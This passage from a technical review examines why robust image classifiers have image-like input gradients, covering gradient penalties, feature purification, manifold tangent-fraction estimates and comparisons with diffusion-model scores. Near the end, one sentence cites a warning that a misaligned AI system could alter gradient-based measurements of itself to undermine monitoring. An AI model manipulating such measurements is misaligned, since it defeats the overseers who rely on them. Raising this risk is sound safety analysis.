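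These values are low. Independent Gaussian noise has an index of about 0.21 for images of this size, so adversarial training raised gradient sparsity only to about the level of random noise. For deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the index rose with the size of the $\ell_\infty$ attack used in training. Even in these networks, most gradient values were close to zero, but very few were exactly zero. Lunk and colleagues also counted values below fixed thresholds, but that count can rise simply because the gradient shrinks.

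Sparsity is also not enough to make a gradient look like an image. Shuffling a gradient's values across pixels changes neither its $\ell_1$ norm nor its Hoyer index, but it turns a picture into noise. The need for accuracy must determine which pixels keep large values, and the theorem does not establish whether those pixels outline an object.

Sparsity is also not necessary for image-like gradients. On CIFAR-10, training against $\ell_2$ attacks did not increase the Hoyer index and lowered it slightly as the attacks grew, as the theory would suggest. But networks trained with $\ell_2$ limits also have image-like gradients, including those Srinivas and colleagues trained on digits next to a letter. Sparsity can therefore help explain why $\ell_\infty$ training gives maps with large blank areas, but it can't be the general reason robust gradients look like images.

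Gradients for the wrong class are also difficult to explain this way. At an ImageNet photograph of a hummingbird, the logit gradients for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" were also sparser and more structured after adversarial training. With many classes, however, the penalty applies to each logit only at images of its own class. Lunk and colleagues suggest that the penalty could still have this effect on wrong-class gradients if the classes overlap enough.

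### Penalising gradients at unperturbed images

If small gradients are what matters, training should not need attacked images at all. Ross and Doshi-Velez had tested a gradient penalty only on digits and letters, and later attempts on ImageNet fell well short of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer by minimising

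$$0.8\,L+1.2\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL\|_1$$

on unaltered ImageNet photographs, with $\varepsilon=4/255$. The penalty has one and a half times the weight that the first-order formula gives. Their network was a Swin Transformer, a design that uses smooth activation functions in place of ReLU. The table gives its accuracy on clean images and under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
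|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap between the last two rows grows from 0.4 to 4.5 percentage points as the attack gets stronger, as expected if the penalty controls only the first-order part of the damage. Each training step took 63% as long as a step of adversarial training with three attack steps. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to about 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

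The activation function made a large difference. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with a smooth activation, either GELU or SiLU, and trained every version with the same recipe.

| Activation | Robust accuracy, gradient penalty | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 30.58% | 33.40% |

With ReLU, the penalty also reduced clean accuracy to 16.94%. A ReLU neuron $\max(0,wx+b)$ has slope $w$ when it is on and 0 when it is off. A small change in $b$ usually leaves that slope unchanged, so the penalty provides little information for learning when a neuron should switch off. A smooth neuron's slope changes gradually with $b$. Even smooth networks needed an optimiser with adaptive step sizes and a very low initial learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training.

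Activation functions may also be too smooth for adversarial training. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation function bends. Robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was best when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, well above SiLU's 0.5. They trained only one network per setting and did not test gradient penalties.

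The 2024 result is no longer as close to the best published robustness. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the leading ImageNet classifier on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy, although the ranking's newest entry dates from 2024. Part of the ten-point gap comes from the leader's size. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' comparison, a larger adversarially trained Swin network was about three points more robust than one of the size they used. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises sensitivity along a few computed directions without differentiating with respect to the input. This takes less computation than three-step adversarial training, but multi-step adversarial training remains substantially better against large perturbations.

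Penalised networks also have image-like gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the logarithm of the loss gradient's size at each pixel with the logarithm of the edge strength there. The average correlation was $-0.44$ for the ordinary network and 0.57 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained networks. A penalty at clean photographs concentrates the gradient on edges as much as adversarial training does. An $\ell_1$ penalty does not depend on where pixels are, so this structure must come from the photographs, the labels and the architecture.

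They also tested the reverse direction by training a network's logit gradients to align with a map of the image's edges, without explicitly penalizing the gradients' size. The network kept 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.80% on clean images. This is much better evidence than the small-image experiments on gradients that resemble the input, though aligning the gradients could also have shrunk them indirectly. Similar penalties on the loss gradient, or on the logit gradient's absolute values, did not work well.

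### Gradients that follow a transport plan

In some robust classifiers, every gradient has the same length, so only its direction needs explaining. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) studies networks whose outputs for two inputs never differ by more than the Euclidean distance between those inputs. For two classes, the loss rewards a high average output on one class and a low average output on the other, and penalizes images that are misclassified or too close to the boundary.

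Leave the penalty aside for a moment, and consider moving all images of the first class onto images of the second so that the total distance is as short as possible. This assignment is the optimal transport plan. If it pairs $x$ with $z$, then $f(x)-f(z)$ can be at most $\|x-z\|$, because of the limit on the output. A classical duality theorem says that the best $f$ reaches this bound for every pair. The output then has to fall at the maximum rate all the way along the straight line from $x$ to $z$. This is possible only if the gradient at $x$ has length 1 and points directly away from $z$, so

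$$z=x-\|x-z\|\,\nabla f(x).$$

Serrurier and colleagues prove that the gradient still follows a transport plan when the loss includes the penalty. If the classes are far enough apart, $x-f(x)\nabla f(x)$ is also the nearest point on the decision boundary. The best attack on such a classifier therefore moves an image towards a member of the other class.

This loss would also correct the tilted boundary in Kim and colleagues' account. For classes at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, the upright classifier $x_1$ separates the average outputs by 2. The tilted classifier $x_1+10x_2$ must be divided by $\sqrt{101}$ to meet the limit on its output, which reduces the separation to about 0.2.

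The ideal gradient is thus a scaled difference between two images, one from each class, which could explain why it looks like an image, whether or not it runs along the data manifold. But a plan that minimises pixel distance may pair a cat with a dog in a different pose, so the difference can include lighting and background as well as the animal.

These networks were 96% accurate at telling cats from dogs, compared with 98% for an unconstrained network, and 67% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 75%. People had clicked on informative features in ImageNet images, and these networks' gradients matched the clicks better than the gradients of any of more than 100 other networks. Changing images along the gradient altered clothes and faces in recognisable ways, but the results were less clear on ImageNet. Serrurier and colleagues suggest that a transport plan may be hard to define for every pair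 of 1,000 classes.

### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, examine what adversarial training changes inside a network. They assume that each input is a sum of a few features from a large dictionary,

$$x=Mz+\xi,$$

where the columns $M_1,\dots,M_d$ of $M$ are features at right angles to one another, only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are nonzero, and $\xi$ is noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of $z$, with weights $w^\star_j$ of similar size.

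They prove that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network produces many neurons whose weights are approximately, up to scale,

$$M_j+\frac kd\sum_{j'\ne j}w^\star_{j'}M_{j'} .$$

Each of these neurons detects one feature, but its weights also contain a small amount of nearly every other feature. This dense mixture correlates with the label on average, so each step of gradient descent adds a little of it. A natural input contains few features and hardly overlaps with the mixture, so ordinary training does not remove it. But an attacker can produce a large response by changing all the features slightly at once.

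With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=27$, and ignoring constants, a perturbation along the mixture changes a neuron's input about 100 times as much as a natural input of the same length does. The mixture is also the larger part of the input gradient. At a natural input, about 27 neurons are active, and their main features add up to a vector of length about 5. Their mixtures all point in the same direction and add up to a vector of length about 7. The gradient of such a network would therefore combine a few relevant features with a stronger pattern that is nearly the same for every input.

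This pattern does not depend on the random starting weights, unlike the leftover component in the networks of Melamed and colleagues. It also persists with more data and under weight decay. Because independently trained networks acquire the same mixture, the account also explains why an attack on one network often fools another.

Allen-Zhu and Li then prove that adversarial training makes the network robust while changing only a small fraction of its weights' total squared length. An ideal robust network in their setting has one thresholded detector per feature, the form that Shah and colleagues conjectured for their data. The theorem guarantees robustness to every perturbation of the given size, so the mixture must lose its influence on the output. However, the theorem does not show that the weights become exactly pure.

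The gradient of a purified network is a sum of a few features, so it is sparse in the dictionary but not necessarily in pixels. This sparsity comes closer to explaining image-like gradients than pixel sparsity does, since a sum of a few edges or object parts would look like part of an image. It also isn't specific to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, as the theorem covers $\ell_2$ attacks too. However, the argument requires the features to be recognisable, which the theory doesn't assume.

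The experiments give some support for this. Allen-Zhu and Li could rebuild CIFAR-10 images from about 4% or less of the first-layer features of an adversarially trained network. In a ResNet-34, the perturbations that raised the loss most were dense before adversarial training but sparser and more like the images afterwards. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) builds on the same account, in which a network learns most of each robust feature during clean training, before adversarial training begins.

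## Measuring how much of a gradient lies along the manifold

A gradient's sparsity and agreement with edges describe how it looks, but they don't show whether it lies along the data manifold. Testing the off-manifold explanation directly requires the manifold's tangent space at each image. Bordt and colleagues estimate this space from an autoencoder's decoder, the part that rebuilds an image from its short code.

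### From an autoencoder to a tangent fraction

The first step is to train the autoencoder. Its decoder $D$ turns each possible code $z$, a list of $k$ numbers, into an image. These images form a surface of at most $k$ dimensions, which stands in for the data manifold.

The second step is to differentiate the decoder at an image's code. The derivative with respect to one code number gives the rate at which each pixel value changes with that number, so it is a direction along the surface. The $k$ derivatives are the columns of a matrix $J$, which has one row for each of the $d$ pixel values, and they span the estimated tangent space.

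The last step is to project the gradient $g$ onto this space and compare lengths. The columns of $J$ are usually not at right angles, so the projection has to correct for their overlap:

$$P=J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top,\qquad \text{tangent fraction}=\frac{\|Pg\|}{\|g\|}.$$

Bordt and colleagues take $g$ to be the logit gradient of the predicted class. For example, the images produced by the decoder $D(z)=(\cos z,\sin z)$ form a circle. At $z=0$ the image is $(1,0)$ and the tangent direction is $(0,1)$, so a gradient of $(3,4)$ has a tangent fraction of $4/5=0.8$. Its normal share is $1-0.8^2=0.36$. By the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues, this is also its off-manifold robustness ratio for very small noise.

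### The random baseline

On average, a random vector has a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length in the tangent space, so its tangent fraction is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. For CIFAR-10, Bordt and colleagues use $k=144$ and $d=3{,}072$, which gives 0.22. Nearly all random vectors of this dimension have a tangent fraction within 0.03 of that value. A gradient with a tangent fraction of 0.22 is therefore no more aligned with the manifold than a random vector.

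The measure becomes useless when the code is long. If $k$ is 90% of $d$, a random vector has a tangent fraction of about 0.95, only 0.05 below that of a perfectly tangent gradient. If $k=d$, every vector scores 1. Bordt and colleagues point out that the best autoencoders of this kind need codes nearly as long as the image. The measure therefore requires an autoencoder with a short code, even though its images are less realistic.

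### Generated digits and reconstructed photographs

Bordt and colleagues made sure in two ways that the images lay on the decoder's surface. For MNIST32, the dataset of generated digits described earlier, they decoded random ten-number codes. They labelled the resulting images with a separate network that was 96% accurate on real test digits. To favour clear digits, they kept each image with a probability equal to the square of that network's confidence.

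Decoding short codes does not produce convincing photographs, so for CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images they passed each real image through an autoencoder and kept the reconstruction with its original label. A network trained on the CIFAR-10 reconstructions reached 94.1% accuracy. The reconstructions also lie on the decoder's surface, but the codes for real photographs may cover only part of the range of possible codes. The tangent space computed from the decoder could then be larger than the data's tangent space.

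Training against $\ell_2$ attacks raised the average tangent fraction on MNIST32 from 0.31 to 0.68. It also raised the fraction on the reconstructed CIFAR-10 photographs, chest X-rays and retina scans.

The gradients of ordinary networks were much closer to chance on photographs. Their tangent fraction averaged 0.27 on the CIFAR-10 images that Bordt and colleagues used for a user study. At that value, the mean squared response to a small random tangent step is 1.6 times the response to a normal step of the same length, compared with about 11 times for the ordinary network on MNIST32. For the X-rays, Bordt and colleagues give a random-vector baseline of 0.20, but the dimensions they state ($k=7{,}168$ and $d=57{,}344$) imply 0.35. Unless those dimensions are misprinted, it is doubtful that ordinary gradients on the X-rays were more tangent than random vectors.

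### The rise and fall of tangency during training

Bordt and colleagues also tracked the tangent fraction while a network learned MNIST32. The fraction started at chance, rose quickly in the first steps of ordinary training, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely, but adversarial training prevented this fall.

The early rise does not depend on meaningful labels, since a network trained on random labels also learned some of the manifold's structure. This fits the proofs for data in a flat subspace, where each update adds a combination of training images to the first-layer weights, whatever the labels are.

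The later fall is evidence that training increases the normal component's share of the gradient in ordinary networks, rather than just failing to remove what the starting weights left. On a curved manifold, updates from other images can add weight in directions that are normal at this image, and the later layers can amplify a normal response that was there from the start. The measurement does not distinguish between these possibilities.

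Processing the gradient of an ordinary network can also increase its tangent fraction. SmoothGrad did not increase it on MNIST32, but it did when Bordt and colleagues enlarged the same images to 256 by 256 pixels. Enlarging the images adds many normal directions while keeping the manifold's dimension at 10, so the result supports the idea that SmoothGrad works by cancelling fluctuations in normal directions.

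Another method, Input × Gradient, multiplies each gradient value by the pixel's value. It had an average tangent fraction of 0.40 on MNIST32, but part of this increase is automatic. The background of a digit is black and hardly varies along the manifold, so multiplying by the pixel values removes gradient values that are almost entirely normal to the manifold. If all the tangent vectors were confined to a fifth of the pixels, random noise restricted to those pixels would have a tangent fraction of 0.22 instead of 0.10.

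### What people saw

The user study had 30 participants, all students and most with no machine learning experience. They compared pairs of maps, choosing the one that better highlighted the object for CIFAR-10 and the more structured one for the digits. They could also answer that the two maps were similar.

| Maps compared | Chose lower tangent fraction | Chose higher tangent fraction | Similar |
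|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: gradient and Input × Gradient | 36 | 217 | 47 |
| Digits: normal and tangent components | 0 | 580 | 20 |
| Digits: two maps for the same image | 143 | 315 | 142 |

The comparison of normal and tangent components had the most lopsided result, but the instructions may have contributed to that. The example of an unstructured image in the instructions was a set of randomly placed red and blue dots, and the example of a structured image was a letter "A". The normal components also looked like scattered red and blue spots.

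The last comparison, with average tangent fractions of 0.32 and 0.38, is closer to the differences found between real maps. Participants chose the more tangent map in 69% of the cases where they had a preference. The gap was wider in the CIFAR-10 comparison (0.27 versus 0.43), but Input × Gradient maps contain the photograph's pixel values, which could make the object easier to recognise regardless of what the classifier does.

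None of the three tasks compared a robust classifier with an ordinary one. In their 2023 version, Bordt and colleagues report the same counts as judgements of perceptual alignment, although the participants had judged only structure for the digits.

### Accurate classifiers with normal gradients

Bordt and colleagues' theorem about wide two-layer networks shows that a classifier can be highly accurate without its gradient being tangent to the data manifold. To illustrate the construction, suppose the data lie on the sides of a square with corners at $(\pm\tfrac12,0)$ and $(\pm\tfrac12,1)$, excluding points within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the line $x_1=0$, and the label is the sign of $x_1$. The classifier $f=x_1$ makes no errors. Its gradient is $(1,0)$ everywhere, which is tangent to the two horizontal sides and perpendicular to the two vertical ones.

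Each pair of sides holds about half the data. Removing the gap and rounding the corners changes the proportions slightly, so the theorem guarantees more than 49% of each kind instead of exactly half. In higher dimensions, Bordt and colleagues use a closed curve that runs along the first coordinate for half its length and at right angles to it for the rest. They prove that the maximum-margin classifier again has a gradient along the first coordinate.

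As with the parallel lines earlier, even the largest possible margin does not make the gradient tangent to the manifold. The nearest points of opposite classes are $2\varepsilon$ apart, and $f=x_1$ puts the boundary halfway between them.

A good explanation may need to be tangent to the manifold, but tangency isn't enough to make an explanation good. The random tangent vectors that looked structured would stay the same if someone replaced the network's weights with random ones, so they fail a basic check on explanations.

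Some tests of explanations may reward tangency by itself. On MNIST32, Bordt and colleagues ranked each pixel by the tangent fraction of a change to that pixel alone, without using the classifier. They then used a benchmark that removes the top-ranked pixels, retrains a network and measures how much accuracy falls. The ranking did better than every gradient-based map. They expect the ranking to fail when images contain irrelevant objects, as in Shah and colleagues' pictures of a digit next to a fixed pattern.

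### From an accurate density to a tangent gradient

In an appendix, Bordt and colleagues connect tangency to the energy-based account. They assume that the density of each class has the form

$$p(x\mid y)=h(r)\,p_{\mathcal M}(x_{\mathcal M}\mid y),$$

where $x_{\mathcal M}$ is the manifold point nearest to $x$, $r$ is the distance between them, and $p_{\mathcal M}$ is a density on the manifold. If the data concentrate uniformly, $h$ is constant up to some distance $\varepsilon$ and zero beyond it. A small normal step inside this band changes neither $h$ nor the nearest point, so the class-conditional score has no normal component. A logit gradient that equals the score must then be tangent. Inside the band, the log density is a function of the nearest manifold point, like those that Wu and Maggioni study.

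Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that uniform concentration may be unrealistic. It is also fragile in high dimensions. If the offsets from the manifold are spread evenly through a ball in 1,014 normal directions, more than 99.99% of them lie in the outermost 1% of the radius. Almost every image would then be at the edge of the band, where a tiny step outwards reduces the density to zero.

If $h$ falls off like a Gaussian instead, their argument gives a score tangent to the manifold only for images exactly on it. Elsewhere, the part of the score normal to the manifold can dominate, as in the earlier example with two classes on a line. They therefore suggest comparing the logit gradient with the gradient of $\log\big(p(x\mid y)/p(x)\big)$, where $h$ cancels because it is the same for every class. By Bayes' rule this ratio equals $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$, so the new target is the gradient of the ideal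 classifier's log-probability. The appendix so supports the off-manifold account of log-probability gradients more than the claim that logit gradients match class-conditional scores.

### Principal components

A simpler estimate of the manifold uses principal components, the directions in which a dataset varies most. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) projected MNIST onto 28 of them and trained networks on the projected digits, so the data lay exactly in a known flat subspace. An ordinary network still reached 92% accuracy. For this subspace, a random vector has a tangent fraction of about 0.19.

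They measured alignment as the gradient's length divided by the length of its projection, which is the inverse of the tangent fraction. They also used this ratio as a training penalty because it was more stable than the alternatives they tried. The penalty and adversarial training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks both made gradients more tangent than ordinary training did. The penalty had a slightly larger effect on tangency, but adversarial training gave much more robustness.

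The flat subspace makes the measurement exact, but it also makes the task easier to explain. He and colleagues proved that, in this setting, ordinary training without a weight penalty cannot change the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to the subspace. Training on attacked images can change that part because those images leave the subspace.

Principal components can overstate how much of a gradient lies along a curved manifold. If the data lie on a circle, the two components span the whole plane, so even a gradient pointing at the centre, perpendicular to the circle, would score 1.

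### The Stable Diffusion autoencoder

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) used the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on very large collections of pictures. The autoencoder compresses a 64 by 64 colour photograph from 12,288 numbers to 256, so the random baseline is 0.14. Storing the tangent directions for about 2,700 photographs of faces took roughly 30 gigabytes.

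Peng and colleagues then continued training a face classifier with a reward for tangent gradients, and saved it at several stages.

| Classifier | Tangent fraction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.53% |
| Aligned, early | 0.253 | 94.92% |
| Aligned, middle | 0.339 | 93.75% |
| Aligned, late | 0.406 | 91.80% |

The gradients showed more recognisable facial features as the tangent fraction rose. Even at 0.406, 84% of the squared length was normal to the estimated manifold. The loss of accuracy is surprising if normal directions carry no information about the label. But a code of 256 numbers may leave out details that distinguish one face from another, and the reward would then discourage the classifier from using them.

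To save computation, Peng and colleagues applied the reward to the sum of all the classes' logit gradients. They justified this with a false inequality between the tangent fraction of the sum and the average tangent fraction over classes. For example, if the first coordinate is tangent and the second is normal, the gradients $(1,10)$ and $(1,-10)$ each have a tangent fraction of 0.10, but their sum, $(2,0)$, has a tangent fraction of 1. A network could therefore get the full reward with logit gradients that are almost entirely normal. In practice, training did change more than the sum, because the loss gradients they measured on generated faces also became more tangent.

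For those faces, the tangent space came from the image generator that produced them. With a generator that turns 512 numbers into a 224 by 224 colour image, the tangent fraction expected by chance is 0.058, and the fraction for an ordinary classifier's loss gradients was only slightly higher. Averaging the gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image raised it, as SmoothGrad did on the enlarged digits.

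### Estimates without a decoder's derivatives

Newer methods avoid differentiating a decoder. *GeoEdit* (2026) makes small changes to a diffusion model's input noise, generates an image from each version, and takes the principal components of the resulting images. These components describe the manifold near one image, unlike those computed from a whole dataset. The error bound is smaller when the changes along the manifold are large relative to the effects of its curvature.

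*Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025) estimates tangent spaces from noisy data points instead of a generative model. The method links nearby points into a graph, finds functions that vary slowly across the graph, and uses their gradients as tangent directions. The points must be close enough together to show the manifold's local shape, which may not be true of a collection of varied photographs.

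Wu and Maggioni's result suggests another shortcut for estimating the tangent space. If a function with several outputs depends only on the nearest manifold point, the gradients of its outputs can span the whole tangent space. But using a classifier's own gradients for this estimate would be circular here, because it assumes that they are tangent to the manifold.

### Errors in the estimated manifold

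An estimated tangent space with too many dimensions hides differences between classifiers. Suppose someone added 100 random normal directions to the ten true tangent directions of MNIST32. The ordinary network's tangent fraction would rise from 0.31 to about 0.43, and a fraction of 0.68 would rise to about 0.72. The fraction expected by chance would rise from 0.10 to 0.33, so the ordinary network's gradient would seem only slightly better aligned with the manifold than noise.

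An error in the estimated tangent direction can raise or lower the measured tangent fraction. If the data lie on the $x_1$ axis, the gradient $(3,4)$ has a tangent fraction of 0.6. Tilting the estimated axis by 10 degrees changes this to 0.73 or 0.45, depending on the direction of the tilt. Random tilts largely cancel over many images, but an autoencoder's errors are unlikely to be random.

The most likely systematic error is blur, because a low-dimensional code loses fine texture. Real variation in fur or grass then counts as perpendicular to the estimated manifold. If ordinary classifiers rely on texture more than robust ones do, their gradients would seem less aligned with the manifold, even if both kinds of classifier had gradients equally aligned with the true manifold.

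Blur in the tangent directions could also make any smooth gradient seem tangent. Suppose the 144 tangent directions for CIFAR-10 contain no finer detail than an image of half the width and height can hold, which has 768 pixel values. A random pattern with the same smoothness would have a tangent fraction of about $\sqrt{144/768}=0.43$, twice the usual baseline. Robust gradients are smoother than ordinary ones, so smoothness alone could explain part of their advantage on photographs. Projecting each gradient onto the tangent space of a different photograph would be a useful control, because an advantage that came only from smoothness would remain.

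MNIST32 avoids estimation errors because the decoder defines the data, so the rise from 0.31 to 0.68 is the most reliable of these measurements. But the choice of decoder still matters. To compare the gradient with the maps derived from it, Bordt and colleagues repeated the whole process, including training the autoencoder, ten times with new random seeds. The methods ranked in the same order nine times, and in the tenth none improved on the plain gradient.

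Even when the manifold is correct, the tangent fraction depends on how the network behaves away from the data, which can't be determined from its ordinary outputs. *How to track your tangent space* warns that this could undermine the monitoring of AI systems, because a misaligned system could in principle change gradient-based measurements of itself without changing the distribution of its outputs.

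Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradients of classifiers ranging from weakly to excessively robust with a learned estimate of the score. This method doesn't require choosing a code length, but its result depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

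## Comparing gradients with estimated scores as robustness increases

Srinivas and colleagues trained networks ranging from barely robust to excessively robust. They measured each network's accuracy, its sensitivity along and off an estimated manifold, and how closely its gradients resembled a diffusion model's score. To their knowledge, nobody had previously compared the gradients of robust classifiers with independent estimates of the score.

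### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The networks were ResNet-18s, and four methods made them robust: gradient-norm regularization, adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ limit, training on images with Gaussian noise, and a smoothness penalty that adds

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_\epsilon\|f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)\|_2^2$$

to the loss. Srinivas and colleagues call the noise method randomized smoothing, although the objective they give covers only the training and not the averaging of outputs afterwards. They varied the strength of each method from almost nothing to a level that ruined accuracy, and used ten random seeds.

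An autoencoder with 128-dimensional codes supplied the tangent directions at each image. The experiment projected random noise onto either the tangent or the normal directions, added the resulting perturbation to the image at a fixed length, and measured the Euclidean distance between the outputs before and after.

For the score they used a published diffusion model, whose denoiser $D$ gives the estimate

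$$\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2},\qquad \sigma=0.5 .$$

They compared this estimate with the classifier's gradient using LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a measure of how different two images look. Their plots show $1-\text{LPIPS}$, so higher values mean the two look more alike.

With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones. As robust training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant, until off-manifold sensitivity was the lower of the two. With even stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The gradients' resemblance to the estimated score rose gradually, peaked at an intermediate training strength and then declined. The trends were similar across the training methods.

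These curves support the trade-off argument, which predicts that accuracy suffers only when the tangent component of the gradient shrinks.

### Weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness

Srinivas and colleagues divide the range of robustness into three regimes. Under weak robustness, the classifier is accurate but not yet less sensitive off the manifold than on it. Under Bayes-aligned robustness, it is less sensitive off the manifold than on it and still accurate, and its gradients resemble the score most. Under excessive robustness, the classifier has also become insensitive along the manifold, so it loses accuracy and its gradients resemble the score less.

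They conclude that a classifier should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal one, which has to respond when a change along the manifold turns one class into another. Standard robustness benchmarks do not separate sensitivity to changes along the manifold from sensitivity to changes off it, so they could reward excessive robustness. The name "Bayes-aligned" is an interpretation, though, because the experiment did not compare any network with a Bayes-optimal classifier.

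On ImageNet, they used adversarially trained ResNet-18s that other researchers had published. The gradients again resembled the estimated score more closely as robustness increased. They estimated the score by shrinking each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and applying a diffusion model for images of that size, with $\sigma=1.2$, so the estimate contains no detail finer than that resolution. They also trained their own networks on ImageNet-64, a version of the dataset at that size, and made some of them excessively robust. In those networks, both accuracy and resemblance to the score declined. The manifold measurements cover only CIFAR-10, so on ImageNet-64 the regimes are identified only from accuracy and resemblance to the score.

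### Reading the sensitivity curves

The point where the two curves cross matters less than it seems to, because the normal share is still 0.96 when the responses to small tangent and normal steps are equal. The normal share would fall below one half only if the on-manifold sensitivity were more than about $\sqrt{2944/128}\approx4.8$ times the off-manifold sensitivity.

If the perturbations are small enough for the gradient to predict the response, the curves imply that the least robust networks have gradients slightly less tangent than a random vector. Bordt and colleagues found that ordinary CIFAR-10 gradients were slightly more tangent than chance, but they used reconstructed images and measured logit gradients instead of responses to finite steps, so the two results may be compatible. In both, ordinary gradients seem to be close to chance on this dataset.

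Comparing the height of one curve across networks is harder, because the outputs are probabilities. In a two-class network, a small change in the difference between the logits changes the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much. That factor is 0.001 when $p=0.999$ and 0.09 when $p=0.9$. If robust training lowers confidence from 0.999 to 0.9, the on-manifold curve could stay flat even though the tangent part of the logit gradient had shrunk by a factor of 90. Comparing the two curves for one network is safer, because the factor is the same for small steps in any direction from the same image.

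These curves could also arise because the autoencoder's tangent directions are smooth, while random perturbations normal to the estimated manifold are grainy. Any training method that first removed sensitivity to fine grain would lower the off-manifold curve first, whether or not real images vary in those grainy directions. Smooth normal perturbations would be a useful control.

### What the score looks like at a clean photograph

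The denoiser is designed for images with noise of strength $\sigma$, but the classifier's gradient is computed at a clean photograph. If $x$ in the formula is that same photograph, the denoiser removes real detail as if it were noise, and the estimated score shows the detail it removed.

A Gaussian model shows which details these are. Suppose each image is a sum of independent patterns, where the amount of pattern $i$ has mean zero and standard deviation $s_i$. If the photograph contains an amount $a_i$, the ideal denoiser keeps $a_i s_i^2/(s_i^2+\sigma^2)$, so the score contains

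$$-\frac{a_i}{s_i^2+\sigma^2}.$$

For a typical amount, $a_i=s_i$, this term has size $s_i/(s_i^2+\sigma^2)$, which is largest when $s_i=\sigma$. In photographs, coarse patterns vary much more than fine ones. The table gives the size of three patterns in the score, with the largest in each row scaled to 1.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Fine pattern, $s=0.05$ | Medium pattern, $s=0.5$ | Coarse pattern, $s=5$ |
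|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 |

The noise level thus determines which scale of detail the score shows. With very little noise the score is mostly grain, and with a lot of noise it is mostly broad patches of light and dark. Srinivas and colleagues chose 0.5 and 1.2 before running the LPIPS comparisons, because the estimated scores looked best at those levels. They therefore did not tune the noise level to the result, but they did compare the gradients with the versions of the score that had the clearest visible structure.

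In this model, the score is the photograph's detail with its sign reversed. A gradient that only traced edges could therefore resemble the score without containing information about the class. Robust gradients tend to follow edges, even on the unrelated photographs used by Wang, Luo and colleagues.

The fixed noise level might also explain part of the peak. An ideal classifier for very noisy images has a different gradient from one for slightly noisy images. Even if every network in the noise-trained series were ideal for its own noise level, comparing them all with a score at $\sigma=0.5$ could still produce a peak, at the network whose gradient showed detail of about the same scale as the score. If the peak moved when $\sigma$ changed, it would not mark a special level of robustness.

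### Logit gradients and class sums

The theorem about Bayes-optimal classifiers concerns log-probability gradients, but the experiment uses logit gradients, which training can change by adding the same function to every logit. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that robust classifiers resist such arbitrary changes because the attack used in their training depends directly on the gradients. But adding the same function to every logit does not alter the attack, so the argument does not rule out this change to the logit gradients.

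For CIFAR-10, the main comparison was between the score from an unconditional diffusion model, which ignores the class, and the sum of all ten logit gradients. In the energy-based reading, the score of the implicit density weights each logit gradient by its class probability, giving $\sum_c p_c\nabla f_c$. For the earlier two-pixel classifier, with logits $3a+2b$ and $3a-2b$, this weighted sum is $(3,1.6)$ at $b=0.55$, while the unweighted sum is $(6,0)$. When a classifier is confident, the weighted sum is nearly the predicted class's logit gradient, but the unweighted sum counts the nine other classes as much as the predicted one.

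The unweighted sum is also a problem because cross-entropy training never changes the average of the last layer's weight vectors. If a network starts from random weights and trains with cross-entropy alone, for example on noisy or attacked images, the sum of its logits remains a random combination of the last layer's input features. The gradient of this sum could look like an image only because the features' gradients do, and it would not show what distinguishes the classes.

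Srinivas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with a class-conditional diffusion model and the logit gradient of the predicted class, and found no qualitative difference. The rise and fall in resemblance therefore does not depend on using the unweighted sum. But if making the gradient and the score class-specific changes so little, the measure may mostly reflect structure that all of a network's gradients share, such as smoothness and edges.

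### LPIPS

LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network, in this case AlexNet, an early image classifier. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that the underlying model is trained on people's judgements of how similar images are. Unlike those images, a gradient has positive and negative values and no natural range of brightness, so it must first be converted into colours. The choice of conversion can change the LPIPS value even when the gradient's direction stays the same.

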